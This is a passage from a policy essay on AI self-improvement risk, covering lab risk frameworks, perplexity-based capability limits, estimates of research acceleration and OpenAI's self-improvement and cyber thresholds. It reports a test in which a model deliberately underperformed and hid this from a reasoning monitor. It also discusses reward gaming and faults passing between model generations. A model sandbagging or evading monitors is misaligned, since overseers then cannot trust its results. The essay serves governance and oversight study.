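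### Who writes the list

A company that names a capability in its framework may later have to delay a product because of it, so it has a reason to leave out capabilities that would be expensive to control. Few people outside the company could tell whether it had done so.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI looked for evidence of how companies handle this. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score came with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

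Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score an imaginary company would get if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 companies.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
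| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk identification, which had the lowest median, covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how a risk could turn into harm. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They tended to concentrate on categories fixed beforehand, such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons. This result is the most relevant to anyone who distrusts the lists, because a company that tests only for the risks it has listed is unlikely to discover that it left one out.

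Other results suggest that few people inside the companies are in a position to challenge the choice. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several companies judged their risks relative to what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry relax its standards.

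The standard was demanding. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also the lead author of the 2025 paper that supplied most of its structure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether each commitment was present rather than how good it was. Google DeepMind and others have since revised their frameworks. It is harder to explain why the median score was only a third of what a company could have scored by copying commitments its competitors had already made.

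None of this shows that capabilities are the wrong thing to classify. A company that would leave out an inconvenient capability could just as easily leave out an inconvenient harm or an inconvenient use. The problem is who chooses, and a public body can partly solve that by choosing some of the categories itself, as the drafters of the European code did. Self-improvement is also an odd case for the cynical explanation. Automating research is close to the heart of what these companies want to do, and several have listed it anyway. (They did, of course, choose where to set the threshold.)

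### A limit on capability in general

If people can't agree on the categories, they could drop them and instead limit how capable AI becomes overall. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026.

Altman and Brockman wanted sufficient safeguards at each threshold, and also limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could move as safety techniques improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. For the first threshold, they wanted the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI's models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

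In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check that labs comply or describe what would happen to a lab that didn't.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a measure alongside other evaluations. Pachocki (2026) had argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published OpenAI's scores.

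To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, and the passage has *N* tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the logarithm of perplexity "cross-entropy loss" or, for the first stage of training, "pretraining loss".

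PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. That looks tiny given the difference in capability between an early chatbot and a model that can break into companies. Pachocki expects the mismatch to grow because some of the uncertainty in text is irreducible, though nobody knows how much. According to Mint's *Explained*, he thinks smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that limit.

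This makes it hard to choose a limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score, and a developer who agreed to stop at 0.75 would not know in advance what a model at 0.75 could do. The score also doesn't measure how a model compares with a person. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. Altman and Brockman wanted to limit how far a model was ahead of people, and measuring that would require another test.

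### Why laboratories' scores are hard to compare

Suppose two labs test their models on the same passage, and both models give it the same probability, for a total loss of 1,200. Lab A's software splits the passage into 1,500 tokens, so its average loss per token is 1,200 ÷ 1,500 = 0.8. Lab B's software splits it into 1,200 tokens, so its average is 1.0. The models predict the passage equally well, but the gap between their averages is as large as the improvement OpenAI reported since GPT-3.5.

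Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that example, but the labs also test on different texts. A model trained on many court judgments will predict court judgments well, even if it is no cleverer than a model trained on something else. Pachocki lists this difficulty himself and hopes that more openness will lead to measures that transfer between labs. Microsoft's head of AI also said that the scores were not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

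Even comparisons among OpenAI's own models are open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, worried that the company's graph may not correct for a change in how it split text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. He still found the figures very useful, and thought the trend within each lab's own models mattered most at first.

That would be enough for each lab to set a limit using its own curve. But labs would again be choosing their own thresholds, and a competitor would have no simple way to tell whether a limit was strict.

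### What perplexity leaves out

A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

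The figures below come from a Chinese report of his reply, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

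Kaplan also warned that developers could game a loss target once it became a rule. A limit on pretraining alone might make alignment worse by pushing them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

Perplexity's gap may matter less now than it did when OpenAI built those models. Mowshowitz thinks almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, but that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. The usual alternative is to limit the computing power used in training. Labs can count operations in much the same way, but a lab with a more efficient method can build a better model with fewer of them. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some of them far fewer. Perplexity would at least reflect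 a more efficient method of pretraining, and finding such methods is a large part of what automated researchers might do.

### Whether a general limit would replace the category

The case for dropping a self-improvement category is that a binding limit would apply however much of the research AI had done, so nobody would have to work out its share. Suppose automation cuts the time a lab needs for its next model from a year to two months. The lab would reach the limit ten months sooner and then have to wait until its monitoring was good enough. Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and he presents it as a strength of perplexity that the measure works "regardless of the degree of automation".

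A limit based on perplexity does not work. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o1 with no visible change in loss, so automated researchers could work on reinforcement learning for years without approaching the limit. Scoring models after all their training would fix most of this problem.

A perfect measure of general capability would still leave out the research process. A model far below the capability limit could put a fault into its successor's training code, by mistake or on purpose, and a lab could let the change through without reading it. Someone has to decide which models may work on training code, what they may change without approval and who checks the results. Those decisions depend on how good the model is at this particular work and how much of it people have handed over.

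Kaplan appears to see it this way. He wants to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", much the same danger that Pachocki has in mind. But according to IT之家, he would combine general capability scores with tracking of how much AI speeds up research, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the labs. He would also have labs wait for a time before using a new model to develop the next one. A general limit could set the point at which a lab must stop, but the lab would still need rules for the research it does before reaching that limit.

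## Is self-improvement dangerous in itself or because it speeds up other dangers?

Most worries about self-improvement concern what the finished models will be able to do and how soon. If those are the only dangers, self-improvement is a risk multiplier, and a company could manage it by monitoring its models' hacking and bioweapons capabilities more closely. A company needs rules for the research itself only if harm can occur while the research is under way, in which case closer monitoring of those capabilities would not be enough.

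People who worry about automated research usually fear one of four outcomes: new dangers arrive before the defences against them, oversight falls behind, faults pass from one model to the next, or one developer or state gets too far ahead. Some of these require a closed loop, in which AI does all the research, while others require only that human researchers get more done.

### Dangers that arrive before the defences

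Suppose researchers are 12 months away from a model that can take over the machines in an intensive-care ward. A defence would take four months to invent and another six for hospitals to install, so it would be ready in ten months, two months before the model. If AI doubled the speed of all research, the model would arrive in six months. The defence would take only two months to invent, but hospitals would still need six months to install it, so it would be ready in eight months, two months after the model.

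The research sped up equally for both sides, but the hospitals lost because installation did not speed up. No closed loop was involved. Faster research might favour the defender in other cases, since a company may need only an afternoon to patch its own servers, while someone building a bioweapon still has to do slow laboratory work.

The danger also depends on which kinds of research speed up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect any runaway acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. Such tasks include breaking into a network but not persuading 3,000 hospitals to replace their equipment.

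Self-improvement is most clearly a risk multiplier when it speeds up AI's progress at hacking. The harm comes from the hacking, which has its own category on most lists, and self-improvement only brings it about sooner.

### Oversight that falls behind

Reviewing a company's research takes people's time, and that doesn't shrink when the research gets faster. METR's work at Anthropic is a good example. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

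In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. If Anthropic was working at twice its old speed, it had by then made progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months.

METR at least saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably have argued that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. A regulator who tests only released models might have concluded the same.

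Cunningham and colleagues also worry about slower institutions, including courts, regulators and democratic procedures. They add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which those elites could use to capture the institutions.

Faster research is enough to cause all of these dangers. Full automation would make them worse, because there might be no person at the company who could explain the work to a reviewer. But a company that waits for full automation before it responds will be late. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for this reason. In its view, the report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

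### Faults that pass to successors

*When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a post on a personal blog, dismisses speed as "the boring risk" and describes self-improvement as a way for errors to pass from one model to the next. For example, a model might grade the practice answers that its successor learns from, and slightly overrate answers that sound confident. The successor would then learn to sound confident, and would have the same weakness or a worse one when it graded answers for the next model.

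A fault can pass from one model to the next whenever the first model's output helps shape the second, even while people are still in charge. But a person who reads a sample of that output might catch the fault and stop it from spreading. In a closed loop, no person reads the output, and a model that checks it may have the same fault. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links the greater risk of losing control to this stage, when systems can fully build their own successors.

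Speed still matters. If each new model has an independent 5% chance of picking up a serious fault that nobody catches, a lab that trains six models a year has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one such fault that year, compared with 5% for a lab that trains one.

This is the best case for calling self-improvement dangerous in itself, because the research process does some of the damage. No amount of testing a model for hacking skill would reveal that it grades badly. Even so, bad grading hurts people only through what the graded model goes on to do. A badly graded chatbot is annoying, while a badly graded model that runs a power grid could kill people, and its other abilities and permissions would be part of that danger.

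### A lead that others can't close

If one lab is six months ahead of another and both double their speed, the lead is still six months but now equals a year of progress at the old pace. The leader will probably get good automated researchers first, and then the gap grows in months too. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power, and ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the US government with capabilities vastly superior to anyone else's.

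Faster research can therefore create a dangerous lead even without a closed loop. It is harder to say whether that lead will keep growing. That depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and on security, because a rival who steals the leader's model catches up at once.

### Karnofsky's tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, tried to explain why AI research belongs on a list of dangerous AI capabilities beside weapons and hacking. Companies had published such lists without saying how they chose the entries. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he proposed six "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger strong and possibly costly protections. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

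A tripwire had to meet five conditions. It needed a plausible threat model, and the protections had to be hard enough to put in place that they required planning ahead. Without those protections, there had to be a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The description had to be specific enough to guide the hardest tests anyone could run, and the capability had to be one that might emerge fairly soon.

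For AI research, Karnofsky set the tripwire at AI that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams for a similar total cost. AI that dramatically speeds up progress by any other means, compared with 2022–2024, would also count, even if it doesn't replace people.

His main reason was the feedback loop. The top teams probably had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and a model that could do their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. He thought this acceleration could bring better weapons, hacking and persuasion, as well as new training methods that might make models more likely to develop dangerous goals. A lead of a few months could also destabilise the balance of power and reward whoever took the least care.

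Most of this argument is that self-improvement multiplies other dangers. The protections he suggested also seem to fit that view, because they are so varied: keeping spies away from the model's weights, planning how to detect AI systems that seek power, and coordinating internationally to stop a race from turning violent.

Karnofsky also gave reasons to test models' skill at AI research that don't depend on a self-improvement loop. AI developers are likely to get good at automating their own work before they automate robotics or surveillance research, so skill at AI research could be an early sign of skill in other fields. The tests also show whether models working together can handle long projects with unexpected problems. These are good reasons to run the tests, but they would apply equally if AI research were harmless.

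There is less evidence of damage from self-improvement than from some of his other tripwires. For hacking, he could point to the NotPetya attack of 2017, which by one estimate cost $10 billion. He called the largest risks from AI research "speculative and highly debatable", but argued that the stakes still justified preparing. That argument is defensible, but it depends heavily on whether the self-improvement loop would be strong.

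### When each improvement speeds up the next

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing effects in the self-improvement loop. Each gain makes the AI researchers better at finding the next one, but further gains take more work as researchers use up the easy ideas.

A simple model shows which force is stronger. Software efficiency is how much a lab can get out of a given amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and nothing else limits it.

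Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month, which halves the time needed. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the previous one. Doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

The table starts from a first doubling of six months. Ten doublings are an improvement of about a thousandfold.

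| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | About 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | Just over 3 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months, so one of its assumptions would have to fail before then. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion assumed that the speedup from better AI would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

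In the same calculations, a six-month lead starts out equal to one doubling in every row. By the third doubling, it equals about 1.3 doublings if *r* is 1.2 and about 0.6 if *r* is 0.7. So with weak returns, a rival that follows the same path slowly catches up.

However, progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1, because *r* doesn't determine how fast the process starts. If a huge automated workforce achieved the first doubling of efficiency in one month, then with *r* = 0.7 the next three would take about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4 months, and efficiency would rise sixteenfold in under seven months. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but a hospital that needed six months to install a defence would be in nearly the same position as in an explosion.

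### What r might be

Cunningham and colleagues estimate essentially the same quantity, which they call the return to R&D, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. By their figures, efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so *r* is about 1, which is the boundary value.

*r* could easily be above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues collected other researchers' estimates of how fast efficiency grows at the frontier, which range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the method and how much of the training process they cover. If research effort triples each year, *r* would be between about 0.8 and 2.1. Growth in research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. Effort may therefore be growing much faster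 than assumed, which would make *r* lower.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the researchers can improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Even at *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last.

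### Chips, experiments and ceilings

The simple model leaves out most of what slows a real lab down. Suppose people spend six weeks of a ten-week project thinking and writing code, and four waiting for experiments to run. AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster. To speed it up further, the lab would need more chips or experiments that use fewer of them.

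Experiments use a large share of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Nobody knows how far clever researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Two of the paper's co-authors tried to measure this, but the result was inconclusive.

AI may also help with only some parts of the work. If a training run has two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Other improvements have a ceiling. Chip-level code that runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

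*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but its speed there is little evidence of how it will do higher up. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a more optimistic conclusion from a similar picture. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has succeeded by pursuing a great deal of low-hanging fruit with extraordinary persistence. If AI research has enough easy problems, agents may keep making progress for some time without solving the harder ones.

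Revenue works against these limits, because better models earn more money, which developers spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback loop that adds to the first but is slower, since data centres take time to build.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

To allow for these limits, Cunningham and colleagues replace the single number *r* with a product of three:

strength = (return to R&D) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms)

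If the strength is above 1, capabilities can keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first term is estimated at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, for the strength to be above 1. This means each extra point on the index has to make the lab's research more than about 15% more productive.

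Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is below 15%, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

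Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from the survey answer. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the same calculation gives about 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop roughly three to seven times too weak.

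Naam also presents evidence that AI does little on its own. OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate without help only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. He contrasts that with about four hours for benchmark-style coding tasks, though he admits that the two figures aren't directly comparable. This is a strong argument against an imminent closed loop, but a weaker one against the dangers that need only faster research, because a model that needs frequent help can still save its user a lot of time.

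### METR's two-to-one estimate

Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up, according to Noahpinion's summary. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The Indian Express quoted the main figure as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. People were still directing the work, mostly with AI as an assistant.

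The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Infobae adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but was not confident about that.

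Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other labs a roadmap for going faster. The commercial motive is obvious, but the safety argument is consistent with the multiplier view that knowing how to speed up AI research is itself hazardous. Withholding the evidence also leaves the public less able to oversee the research.

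A doubled pace does not mean the loop is running away. Suppose the loop's strength is 0.6, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply. Each improvement that people find then leads, through better AI, to another 0.6 of an improvement, which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so progress would settle at 2.5 times its former pace. That is close to METR's estimate, though the match is partly luck because the 9% is so doubtful.

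The same formula gives five times the pace at a strength of 0.8 and ten times at 0.9, so a loop too weak to sustain itself can still leave regulators far behind. The strength may also be rising. In informal polls, staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with an earlier model. METR gave the polls very little weight, but if research effort did double between those two models, the increase would have met the 15% condition unless the newer model was at least five index points ahead.

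Noahpinion argues that the debate over an intelligence explosion may be the wrong one to have. That seems right for most of the harms here. Late defences, lagging oversight and a dangerous lead all become more likely if AI progress doubles or triples in speed, even with people still in charge. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* said they care about the loop because they want to forecast capabilities. For that purpose, a loop strength of 0.9 matters almost as much as one of 1.1, at least for the first few years.

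### Using the speed for safety

Faster research would also bring benefits sooner, so delaying it does some harm. Anthropic thinks that AI that can build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare. Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, protections should prevent more damage than they cause, including the damage from holding back useful AI.

Automated researchers could also work on safety. They could look for faults in a successor's training data, build better monitoring tools or study why models deceive people. If safety research sped up as much as everything else, the lab would be no worse prepared for each new model than it is now.

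Safety research probably won't speed up as much as capabilities research by default. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. An engineer can see within hours whether a change made training 10% cheaper. It is much harder to tell whether a change made a model honest when nobody is watching, and a model that has learned to please its graders might produce safety research that pleases them too. Some safety work is easier to check, such as repairing a software flaw or catching sabotage that testers have planted, so a lab could start there.

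A lab can also choose how to use the time it saves. If automation cuts the work on its next model from 12 months to six, the lab could release the model six months early. It could also keep the original date and spend the other six months on testing, which would give the hospitals as long to prepare as before. But a lab that waited while its competitor released early would lose customers, and it would have little way of knowing beforehand what the competitor would do.

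## Can self-improvement be given a threshold that triggers safeguards?

A lab that is racing a competitor probably won't stop to test its next model unless it has promised to stop at a definite point. A capability threshold is meant to set that point in advance. A lab can define a threshold for hacking by naming the kind of system the model must be able to break into, but a threshold for self-improvement requires the lab to describe a change in the pace of its own work and then notice when that change has happened.

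OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good test case because it sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity but stayed below High in self-improvement. Three days after publishing the report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern".

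### High and Critical

OpenAI calls a capability High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it brings a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The table paraphrases the definitions in the April 2025 framework.

| Threshold | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | The model helps as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
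| Critical | With no human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | The model fully automates AI research, as shown by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

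The cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do against a target. The flaw-finding model would reach High if it could carry out a whole break-in at a reasonably well-defended hospital. Testers in two countries could set up the same hospital network, run the same model against it and expect similar results.

OpenAI defines its High threshold for self-improvement by a model's effect on its own staff. A model might have that effect at OpenAI, where researchers have plenty of computing power and tools built around the model, but fall well short of it at a university. Testers therefore can't tell whether a model meets the threshold by examining the model alone. They also have to estimate how much OpenAI's researchers would get done in 2026 if they still worked as they did in 2024, even though some of them may not have worked there then.

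### Twenty weeks, ten weeks or four

OpenAI's example of the faster pace in the Critical threshold is a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, completed in "just 4 weeks". If four weeks is a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, it took 20 weeks then. Anthropic has used a doubling of pace as its standard, according to the online critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. A doubling would cut those 20 weeks to ten.

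The threshold also requires the faster pace to last for "several months". The table assumes six months, as the critique does.

| Pace compared with 2024 | Time per generation | Generations in six months | Progress in six months, at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 weeks | 1.3 | 6 months' worth |
| Twice as fast | 10 weeks | 2.6 | 12 months' worth |
| Five times as fast | 4 weeks | 6.5 | 30 months' worth |

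By the time a lab met the condition in the bottom row, it would have gone through six new generations of models. The critique estimates this as roughly three years' progress, though its own assumptions give two and a half. It also assumes that the lab jumps straight from its old pace to five times that pace, which favors OpenAI. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times over a year, the lab would make three years' progress in that year, before the several months required by the condition had begun.

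Google DeepMind uses an increase in pace to set the lower of its two research thresholds, below full automation, while OpenAI uses one at its higher level. A company that had tripled its pace with people still directing the work could well have crossed Google DeepMind's lower threshold, but it would not have met OpenAI's condition of a fivefold gain.

### Leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator, which changes before the event people care about, and the fivefold gain a lagging indicator, which changes afterwards. The company can test whether a model can run experiments before putting it to work, but it can measure how quickly new models have arrived only after those models exist.

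A lagging indicator reflects everything that slows research, such as a shortage of chips. It is also harder for a model to falsify. In one set of tests, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read its written reasoning. The monitor caught none of the cases on Monorepo-Bench, a coding test that OpenAI had previously used to measure self-improvement. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model ever tried this covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the result shows that it can hide a poor effort but is little evidence of whether it would. But if new models were arriving every four weeks, OpenAI would know that research had sped up, whatever the models' test scores were.

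If the worry is that oversight will fall behind, a rule that waits for six generations to appear is too late, because oversight can fall behind before then. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the leading indicator for the same reason, since a model that already does research better than the best people also gives little warning.

That criticism is too harsh on the framework as a whole. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision, and that a model only forecast to reach Critical also needs extra protection. It also says that by the time a model reaches High, the earlier threshold, it should have made significant progress on the security, operations and safety research that Critical would require. The framework can therefore give enough warning if models reach High long enough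 before Critical and OpenAI recognises when they do.

Measurement is a bigger problem. The critique points out that the framework gives no way to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch of how fast pre-training becomes more efficient. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which I take to be the time for efficiency to double. Suppose a lab now doubles its efficiency every two months. If the earlier doubling time was 4.5 months, the lab is going 2.25 times as fast, which is far below the Critical pace, but if it was 14.3 months, the lab is going more than seven times as fast, which is well past it. OpenAI can make a better estimate from its own 2024 records, but outsiders don't have them.

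METR's estimate for Anthropic, an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, better shows what careful measurement can do. The whole interval is below five, so a company could probably use a similar study to establish that it had not reached OpenAI's Critical pace. But the interval includes two, so Anthropic can't tell from the study whether its pace has doubled. (METR compared the new pace with the period before October 2025, so a company using a 2024 baseline would have to add any acceleration in between.) A low threshold gives more warning but is the hardest to detect with present methods.

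The critique proposes measuring a model's skill instead of the pace of research. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Under the proposed rule, development would halt when an independent body found that this length had reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a major machine-learning conference. This threshold would be a much clearer leading indicator than "superhuman". If the length doubled every three and a half months, as the critique estimates, a company whose model could manage one-month tasks would have about that long to prepare.

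The rule would be expensive to apply, though. Testers would need a set of two-month research tasks and a good estimate of how long each one takes a person. Having one expert attempt each of 20 tasks would mean paying for 40 months of skilled work, and some tasks might be out of date before the experts finished.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical at hacking

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking skill was Critical. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Over the next few weeks it gathered more evidence, of a kind that is hard to get for self-improvement.

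OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and exploited that instead. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

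OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack. They supplied the source code, ordinary research tools and a goal, but under their own rules, they could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in no more than 12 hours.

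Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's result fits poorly with the Critical label. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and its own experts had shown success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher rating in a borderline case, which is the right direction to err in. Applying the cyber threshold therefore took judgement too, but the people judging could argue about particular break-ins, each of which either worked or didn't. OpenAI also reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that the flaws are real. Nobody outside a lab is in a similar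 position to confirm that its research has sped up.

### An intern who is not yet a mid-career engineer

For self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra five kinds of task:

- find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix
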